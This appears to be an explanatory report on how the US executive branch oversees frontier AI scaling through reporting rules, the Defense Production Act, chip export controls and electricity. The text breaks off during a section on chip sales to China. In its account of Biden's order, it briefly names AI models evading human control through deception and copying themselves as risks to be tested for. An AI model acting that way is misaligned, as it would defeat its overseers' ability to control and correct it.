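# US Executive Oversight of Frontier AI Scaling: Federal Tools over Models, Chips and Electricity

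## What does scaling AI consume, and what can a president order?

The US executive branch, meaning the president and the federal departments and agencies, oversees the growth of artificial intelligence through two sets of powers. The first covers AI models and the companies that develop them, and the second covers the advanced chips, electricity, land and cooling water those companies need. Congress wrote most of the statutes for other purposes, such as regulating arms exports, wartime production and air pollution, and two administrations have tried to apply them to AI since October 2023.

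Frontier models are AI systems at or near the highest level of general capability when they are built. The main American developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

### What developers buy with computing power

A model of this kind consists largely of parameters, adjustable numbers that can number in the trillions. In training, the developer passes text through the model in fragments called tokens and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. One answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but answers add up when OpenAI alone serves around a billion people.

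Developers keep scaling because, according to the research institute Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), training with more compute, power and data has consistently produced better models. Companies can also predict the gains fairly well before spending the money. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta planned its largest model of that year. Meta trained many small models on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations and fitted a curve, known as a scaling law, to the results. For the planned budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the curve pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters. Using the small runs and some older models, Meta also forecast the large model's score on a benchmark called the ARC Challenge, and the forecast was only slightly low. This was only one benchmark, and the paper warns that scaling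 laws can be noisy, but a company that can estimate how much a bigger run will improve its model can more easily raise the money for it.

### A worked example, from operations to electricity

Take an imaginary model with 10^12 parameters (one trillion) and 1.67 × 10^13 training tokens. The example is illustrative and describes no real system. The standard approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

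The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change. Here the formula gives about 10^26 operations, which is also the threshold US policy most often uses to identify very large models.

A model's advertised size is a poor guide to the compute used to train it, because many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and only those active parameters count toward the total. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, estimates that training Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. The model has 400 billion parameters, but only 13 billion are active, so the estimate is about a thirtieth of what the full parameter count would suggest.

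Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips comparable to NVIDIA's H100 and gets 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second from each. The cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, the cluster draws 150 megawatts and uses about 104 gigawatt-hours over the run.

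The assumed speed is consistent with NVIDIA's figures and with a real training run. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100 in the 16-bit number format common in training, but a footnote in its datasheet halves that figure for work without sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the calculation. The example assumes 40 percent of the realistic ceiling of about 990 trillion. Meta's engineers got almost exactly that speed, 400 trillion per chip, from 16,384 H100s while training Llama 3.

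An H100 chip alone draws up to 700 watts, but NVIDIA rates a server with eight of them at up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip before cooling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus cluster needed 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips in March 2025, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The paper also puts an average American household's electricity use at 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year, so the example's single run uses as much electricity as about 9,600 households do in a year.

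The energy a run uses depends on its size and the efficiency of the chips, while the power draw depends on how fast the developer wants to finish. With 200,000 chips, the same run would take two weeks, draw 300 megawatts and still use 104 gigawatt-hours. Meta's 16,384 chips would have needed about 67 days of uninterrupted work for a run less than half that size. So an official who limits a company's grid connection mostly slows its training, and the company can still train a large model if it is willing to wait.

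The example also leaves a lot out because it covers only one successful run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, the latter more than twelve times the example's cluster. Roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to inference and the other half to research and development (R&D). In 2024, at least, most R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule that applies to one training run therefore covers a small part of what a developer consumes, whereas a rule on chips or electricity covers all of it.

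### How large the frontier is, and how fast it grows

In 2024, a 150-megawatt cluster would have been among the largest anywhere. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first as of November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 in Memphis (946) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

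Those figures cover only computing hardware, while the example's 150 megawatts include cooling. Epoch AI's default allowance for cooling and other overhead at an Amazon site is about 20 percent, which would bring New Carlisle to around 1,240 megawatts, enough for eight of the example's clusters. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values. The largest planned site on its list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts for hardware alone in 2028.

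The order changes when sites are ranked by computing capacity, because chips differ in how much work they do per watt. Colossus 2 leads with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site were used for the example's run of 10^26 operations, at the same efficiency, it would finish in about two days. That is unlikely in practice because sites run many jobs at once, but it gives an idea of how quickly 10^26 operations has become an ordinary amount of computing.

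Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of fourfold to sixfold, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. As of July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the example. There may be larger runs, since most developers no longer publish their training compute.

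Electricity demand grows more slowly than compute. Pilz and colleagues studied the ten leading AI supercomputers at each point between 2019 and 2025 and found that power needs doubled every year, while hardware costs nearly doubled. Computing performance grew 2.5-fold a year, about equally from more chips and from better ones, and performance per watt rose 34 percent a year. The power trend has since held for at least twenty months. Doubling yearly from 300 megawatts in March 2025 gives about 950 megawatts in November 2026, and New Carlisle is somewhat above that.

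If the trend continues to 2030, a single system would have two million chips, require $200 billion of hardware and draw 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues think industry can probably find the chips and the money but doubt that it can find that much power in one place. Companies might respond by spreading one training run over several sites, which would leave no single data center for a regulator to watch. Another reason for caution about the extrapolation is that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that source could run out after 2027 unless developers add chips faster. But the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with every nine months in the earlier years that Pilz and colleagues measured.

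Ownership has also shifted from public to private hands. Companies held about 40 percent of the computing power in the Pilz dataset in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025, and roughly three quarters of the total was in the United States. The dataset captures only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so these shares are approximate, but the shift is too large to be explained by incomplete coverage. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so the developer, the owner of the chips and the customer of the electric utility may be three different firms. Most of the hardware is within reach of US law, but it is private property, so a president who wants to direct its use needs legal authority over private companies.

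### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. A president can use one to tell the Commerce Department to draft a rule, tell agencies which software to buy, or cancel a predecessor's order. It can place a new duty on a private company only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was about to strike. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons, so he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman cited no statute authorizing the seizure. His lawyers relied on the Constitution's general grant of executive power and on his role as commander in chief. The companies obeyed under protest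 and sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power for labor disputes in 1947.

The case bears directly on AI because it involved the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president prioritize contracts, allocate materials and collect information from industry. At the time, the act also included a procedure for requisitioning property. The government had not followed that procedure, which its lawyers argued was too cumbersome for the emergency. Truman lost in part because he bypassed a statute that might have given him some of what he wanted.

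Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion than on Black's. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. Where Congress has been silent, he saw a "zone of twilight" in which the president's authority may depend more on events than on abstract theory. Much of AI policy falls in or near that zone. If a president ordered a developer to stop a training run, government lawyers would have to find the authority in a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, and the two sides would argue in court over whether that law covers the order.

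An executive order can use powers that Congress has already given the president. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act to have the Commerce Department require reports from the developers of very large models. A later president can revoke such an order without a vote in Congress, as President Trump did on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Trump's order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary process for giving the government early access to some of them. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order's section on frontier models cannot be read as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An agency therefore cannot cite that section as the basis for a license, but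 it keeps any power it holds under a statute, such as the power to license exports.

### What happens to a company that refuses

Some federal powers are compulsory. A company that ships controlled chips abroad without the required license faces fines or prosecution, whether or not it agreed to the rule.

Other tools attach a condition to a benefit. In July 2025 Trump directed agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). A developer that ignores those principles loses federal sales but can still sell to everyone else. The administration has used the same method on the states. A December 2025 order ties certain federal funds to whether a state has AI laws that the administration considers onerous. The influence of such a condition depends on how much the developer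 or state needs the benefit.

Breaking a voluntary agreement carries no legal penalty. The June 2026 framework is voluntary, and so is the accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed with Trump in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Such agreements also tend to use soft language. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced in December that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027.

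In practice, a company may find a voluntary request hard to refuse. Taft's lawyers expect that taking part in the June framework may become an industry norm and that its tests may shape later purchasing rules. McDermott's lawyers see a risk that the framework will become a standard of care, which courts use to decide whether a company was negligent. Both firms made these predictions for clients soon after the signing, so they don't show what has happened since. Such pressure is plausible, though, because a developer that sells to federal agencies, and whose suppliers need export licenses and grid connections, has reasons outside the agreement to stay on good terms with the government.

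The table lists the agencies that matter most for AI and the strongest action each can take without a company's consent. It omits the Defense Production Act because that law gives its powers to the president, who delegates them to several departments.

| Agency | Main legal basis | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A license before a company exports controlled chips or technology, or releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States |
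| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Department | No regulatory statute of its own | Nothing; it tests models by agreement with developers |
| National Security Agency | National Security Agency Act of 1959 and presidential directives | No submission of models by developers; it can give binding security directions to agencies that run national security systems |
| Energy Department | Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | In an emergency, that power plants run and that utilities connect or deliver power |
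| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Federal Power Act | Changes in the rates and terms of interstate transmission and wholesale power sales; the states keep most of the rest |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Clean Air Act | A permit before anyone builds a major source of air pollution, such as a large gas-fired plant beside a data center; states issue most of these permits |
| Federal Trade Commission | Federal Trade Commission Act | Documents and answers in an investigation and, through enforcement orders, an end to unfair or deceptive practices |

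None of the seven has a general power to approve a frontier model before its developer trains or releases it.

### Policy from October 2023 to December 2026

- October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, with its reporting duty for very large models.
- November 2023: the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute, which it renamed CAISI in June 2025.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models.
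- January 2025: BIS issued a worldwide licensing rule for advanced AI chips.
- January 2025: Trump revoked Biden's order and signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.
- May 2025: the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the worldwide chip rule.
- July 2025: the White House published its AI Action Plan, and Trump signed orders on federal purchases of language models and on faster permits for data centers.
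- October 2025: the Energy Secretary asked FERC to write rules for connecting customers that draw more than 20 megawatts.
- December 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- May 2026: the White House postponed the signing of a frontier-model order over worries about American competitiveness.
- June 2026: Trump signed that order as Executive Order 14409, after his staff had cut the proposed review window from 90 days to 30.
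- September 2026: six AI companies signed the voluntary accord with Trump.
- December 2026: the signatories agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027.

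## Can the government find out who is training a very large model?

No federal rule now requires a developer to tell the government that it is training a very large model. President Biden's order of October 2023 required this for about a year. The Commerce Department collected a first round of reports in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order before the department had issued a permanent rule.

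### What Biden's order required

In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to do so. The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to the version it sold.

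Nobody can be sure that a model fits that description until it exists, so Biden also set numerical thresholds that applied until the department defined its own. The main threshold was 10^26 training operations, but it was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models themselves.

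Developers had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a copy) and how they guarded the weights. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for harmful or unexpected behavior. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, these results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

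On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. By September it had initial answers from major developers and computing providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense, so outsiders can't tell how much the government learned from them.

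### The quarterly reports that BIS proposed

In September 2024, BIS proposed replacing the one-time survey with an ongoing reporting requirement. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) kept Biden's main thresholds but changed the definition of a computing cluster.

| What triggers a report | Biden's order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 training operations | The same |
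| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 training operations | The same number, in a separate survey |
| A computing cluster | 10^20 operations a second, in a single data center, with network links above 100 gigabits a second | More than 10^20 operations a second without sparsity, with links above 300 gigabits a second; no single-site condition |

Without the single-site condition, a company could not have avoided reporting a cluster just by dividing it between two buildings with a fast connection.

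The duty applied to US companies (including their foreign branches), citizens and permanent residents, and anyone else located in the United States. It worked as follows:

1. By April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, a firm emails BIS if it is carrying out a reportable training run or acquiring a reportable cluster, or plans to within six months.
2. BIS sends the firm questions on the subjects in Biden's order, and the firm has 30 days to answer all of them.
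3. If BIS finds a submission incomplete, the firm has 14 days to correct it. If BIS only wants an answer clarified, the firm has seven days, though it can ask for more time.
4. A firm that has reported once must keep confirming each quarter that it has nothing further to report. It can stop after seven such quarters in a row.

The proposal did not require companies to get permission before training a model. A company could start training before BIS asked it any questions, and the proposal gave BIS no way to stop the run.

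Training the hypothetical trillion-parameter model described earlier takes 1.002 × 10^26 operations, just over the reporting threshold for models. Its 100,000 H100s have a theoretical maximum of about 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, just under the threshold for clusters, so the cluster's owner would not have had to report it. BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Otherwise, a developer could have halved its total by counting the pair as one.

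A developer that decided on the imaginary 29-day run in late April could have finished it well before BIS received notice on July 15. But companies usually plan their largest runs further ahead, and the six-month window would probably have covered most of them.

BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in 2024, and that all or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer than the threshold of 10^26 operations to train. Training runs such as Grok 4's have since passed that threshold.

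### Does a survey power reach this far?

Biden relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as necessary or appropriate to administer the act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. BIS regularly uses the section to survey defense-related industries about matters such as employment, supply chains, finances and production.

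Critics objected that Biden was stretching a survey power into safety regulation. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, noted that the order was driven by broad worries about AI, including discrimination and job losses, but relied on a Cold War defense law for its testing and reporting requirements. Industrial surveys normally cover what an industry can produce, but Biden wanted software companies to report their future plans and safety test results, and BIS wanted updates every quarter with no end date.

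The workload was also unusually heavy. BIS estimated that the AI reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. If 15 companies reported, that would be about 330 hours each, or more than 80 hours a quarter. BIS put the average response to its general survey program at 11 hours in its 2025 renewal request, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*.

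BIS had argued in the proposal that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know how many companies were building such models and whether it should encourage more of them. The government also had to know whether the models were reliable, since an accident with a military product could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or steal them. BIS wanted the red-team results because the government might need to invest in defenses if a model could help an adversary build a weapon.

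BIS probably had the better argument for asking about the number of models and the location of clusters, since these are close to ordinary questions about industrial capacity. Asking about tests for self-replication was harder to justify, because their link to defense production depends on what an adversary might someday do with a model. Judges would have had to interpret the statute themselves, since the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). The government could still have pointed out that section 705 leaves the choice of what is "necessary or appropriate" to the president's discretion. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on this.

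Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. A note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records the revocation (90 Fed. Reg. 8240). BIS never completed the reporting rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not finalized, so it is not binding. But the revocation did not affect section 705, which is a statute.

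### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

A developer in another country could rent American servers without falling under the reporting proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Biden wanted cloud companies to report those customers. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed that January, combined his instructions with a Trump order from January 19, 2021. Trump had told the Commerce Department to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers, mainly to make hackers easier to trace.

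Under the proposal, an American cloud provider would verify the identity of its foreign customers and make sure that foreign companies reselling its services did the same. It would also report to the Commerce Department when it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Biden's order provisionally defined such a model as one whose training needed more than 10^26 operations and a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. The provider would name the customer and disclose the training run in its report. If a foreign reseller refused to pass on the same information, the provider would have to stop it from reselling.

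The legal basis here was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Relying on it avoided the dispute over section 705 but limited the duty to foreign customers.

Cloud providers had no standard set of identity data at the time and normally asked for just an email address and a payment method. Some companies and trade groups told BIS that skilled hackers would get around any check. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, cited Volt Typhoon in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). This Chinese state-sponsored hacking group stayed hidden for a long time by using valid accounts. The objection is convincing for a hacker who rents a few servers, but less so for a customer training a frontier model. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the hypothetical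 10^26 run would cost about $140 million to rent. A provider would notice a customer spending that much, although the customer could still hide its identity behind a shell company.

Other commenters warned that developers would take their business to foreign clouds, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Some wanted the Commerce Department to drop the disclosure duty. Akin Gump's lawyers still expected a final rule, but FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a database entry for the proposal, shows none. Trump removed the instruction to report AI training when he revoked Biden's order, but his own 2021 order on identity checks stayed in place, so the department could still finish the identity-check half of the rule.

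In November 2026 BIS returned to the problem of foreign customers with new export controls. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a chip supplier now needs a license if it knows a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. If the data center refuses to answer questions about its customers, the government presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to ask, and they must look beyond the immediate customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country.

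The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 760 H100s, using NVIDIA's 16-bit figures. A customer with that many chips would need around ten years to complete 10^26 operations, so the new rule covers far smaller customers than the 2024 proposal would have. But according to Katten, its main target is Chinese companies renting computing power in third countries. The rule applies to chip exports and does not require a cloud provider in Virginia to report that a foreign customer is training a model there.

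### Is training compute a good trigger?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using training compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so it can calculate the total compute months before there is a model to test. Others can also check the calculation, because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long.

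The main complaint in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) is that compute can work as a screen but does not define risk. Developers can arrange their training to stay just under a threshold, and they keep finding more efficient methods. Suppose those methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. If the first company to reach some dangerous capability uses 2 × 10^26 operations, a competitor could match it a year later with about 7 × 10^25 and would not have to report. A fixed threshold can therefore identify the first developer to reach a capability and miss the ones that follow.

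Post-training, meaning further training after a model has learned to predict text, creates another gap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provides an example with published numbers. Its V3 model used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In January 2025 the company reported that this had raised the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek later said the extra training took roughly 4 percent as many chip-hours as training V3. The company then had the model answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 86.7 percent without any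 more training.

An American company that did the same would not have reached the 10^26 threshold at any stage. A mathematics score does not measure danger, but developers can use the same methods to improve a model's programming, which matters a great deal for cyberattacks.

BIS had partly anticipated this by defining training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a very large post-training run could have triggered a report by itself. But BIS proposed no rule for adding successive runs together, and it left out computing used for inference. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, adds the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total. This can bring a model over the threshold if it started close, but it would make no difference for a model like DeepSeek's.

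As ordinary frontier runs grow past 10^26, the threshold also requires more companies to report models that may pose no unusual risk. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to update the number regularly, but raising it makes the efficiency problem worse, because a smaller model with better training then falls even further below it. De Mooy would keep a public threshold as an administrative screen and add tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for major changes after training, and a power to revise the criteria.

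These objections are strong reasons not to use compute to decide which models are dangerous, but they matter less if the government only wants to know who is planning a very large run. Officials can't find this out early from a capability test, such as the classified one in the June 2026 framework, because they need a model to test.

### What the government can learn without asking nicely

Federal agencies can find out more about hardware than about models. BIS sees applications for export licenses, and under the November 2026 rule it also gets monthly reports from US-headquartered companies that receive controlled chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Air permits can reveal a large gas-fired plant beside a data center. Officials can use such records to estimate how much computing power a company has, but not to determine what it is training.

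The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents about the models themselves in an investigation. BIS could also send developers another survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, as it did in January 2024 without waiting for a final rule. The Act would have to remain in force and the administration would have to want the answers, but no new AI statute would be needed.

Congress can also compel testimony and documents, and may soon do so more often. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and that their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. A subpoena can produce detailed answers about one company at one time, but it is a poor substitute for quarterly notices from the whole industry because investigators have to know whom to ask.

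The rest depends largely on what developers choose to disclose. They have no general federal duty to report their training compute, how they protect their weights or what their red teams found, and the voluntary framework of June 2026 does not change this. Some advocates want Congress or the administration to go further. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

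State law provides a little more information. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Federal officials can read the published documents, but the law does not require a company to announce a large training run before it begins.

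## Can the government control who gets the chips?

The government can decide which foreign buyers get advanced AI chips, but it does not ration them among American developers. A supplier needs a license to send an NVIDIA H200 to China, while OpenAI or Meta needs no agency's approval to buy as many chips as NVIDIA will sell it for use in the United States.

### How the chip controls work

BIS began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the main reason is that China wants the chips to train models that would help its military overtake the militaries of the United States and its allies.

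An exporter first checks the chip's performance. The main category of controlled chips starts at 4,800 units of total processing performance, the same measure (speed multiplied by the number of bits) that BIS uses for rented computing. The H100 and H200 both score about 15,800. A chip that scores at least 1,600 is also included if its "performance density", its score divided by its area in square millimeters, is 5.92 or more. For example, a hypothetical 300-square-millimeter chip with a score of 2,400 would have a density of 8, so BIS would control it even though its score is half the 4,800 threshold. BIS added this test in October 2023 so that buyers could not match a restricted chip by combining several smaller ones, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

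Chip designers can aim just below any fixed limit. The 2022 rule covered only fast chips that also exchanged data with each other very quickly, so NVIDIA made the H800, which had slower links but did arithmetic as fast as an H100. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. BIS dropped the link-speed condition in 2023, and NVIDIA designed a much slower chip for China, the H20. In April 2025 the government stopped those sales too, using an is-informed letter, which requires one named company to get a license without changing the rule for everyone else, but it reversed this decision a few months later.

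The exporter then checks the destination and the buyer. Before November 2026, exports to about 40 countries needed a license, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS normally refused applications for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Under the 2023 rule, it normally approved them for countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany need a license too, because BIS considers where the ultimate parent is headquartered. The controls also cover chips that factories in Taiwan make with American technology.

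Finally, the exporter has to consider how the buyer will use the chips. An exporter that knows of a prohibited use, such as work for Chinese military intelligence, needs a license even if the destination doesn't normally require one. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by ignoring warning signs.

### The caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

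In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended chip export licensing to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups and limited how much computing power most of them could import. The table converts the limits into H100s.

| Destination | Limit on total processing performance | Roughly how many H100s |
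|---|---|---|
| 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan | No fixed cap for companies based there or in the United States, if they certify that they will follow the rules | No cap |
| China and other countries under US arms embargoes, plus Macau | BIS presumes that it will refuse | None, in most cases |
| All other countries: small orders without a license | 26.9 million a year per buyer | 1,700 |
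| All other countries: ordinary licensed imports | 790 million per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| All other countries: a data center company that BIS has approved | 5.064 billion per company in each country by 2027 | 320,000 |

A government in the last group could have doubled its country's limit of 50,000 chips by giving the US government security assurances. BIS set the approved companies' allowances at a level it expected to be about a year behind the largest training clusters.

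The country caps would have allowed large models while making it hard to keep up with the frontier. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take them more than nine months.

The rule also limited where American companies could put their own chips. A US cloud company that wanted blanket permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those other countries.

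### The control on model weights

BIS also restricted the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer has not published) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The agency reasoned that thieves can send stolen weights anywhere instantly, while smugglers have to move chips physically.

A developer would have needed a license or an exception to store such weights in another country. The exceptions covered American and allied companies storing them in allied countries. Foreign customers could still have used the model over the internet. For example, OpenAI could have used a server in Virginia to answer questions from São Paulo, but it would have needed authorization to put the weights on a server in Brazil.

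BIS exempted published weights, so a developer needed permission to send weights to a single secure data center abroad but not to publish them for anyone to download.

### From non-enforcement to a new rule

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, and many objected. In April, the Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that the rule created a quota system for "mainstream computing products" whatever the buyer wanted them for, and argued that this would endanger American leadership (SIA, 2025). On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told his staff not to enforce it in the meantime. The older controls on China and the Middle East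 stayed in force (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

The interim period lasted 18 months, until BIS formally removed the country tiers, the caps and the control on weights on November 19, 2026. In June, the Commerce Department had separately imposed a license requirement on Anthropic's models. The replacement has no national quotas. India and Poland, which would have had caps, can now import chips without a license in most cases, while Malaysia and four other countries are subject to the new license requirements described earlier. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates also has new terms, with an exception for deals between companies that the government has already approved.

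The new limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies apply even to chips already installed abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign data center needs authorization if it begins selling more than the permitted amount to such companies, even if it imported its chips legally. Data centers that were already selling more than that have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out a dispute over whether the export statute covers rented computing at all.

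### How many H200s reached China?

While the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was tightening the rules on rented chips, it was approving direct sales to China. Trump announced in December 2025 that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25 percent. The next month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second.

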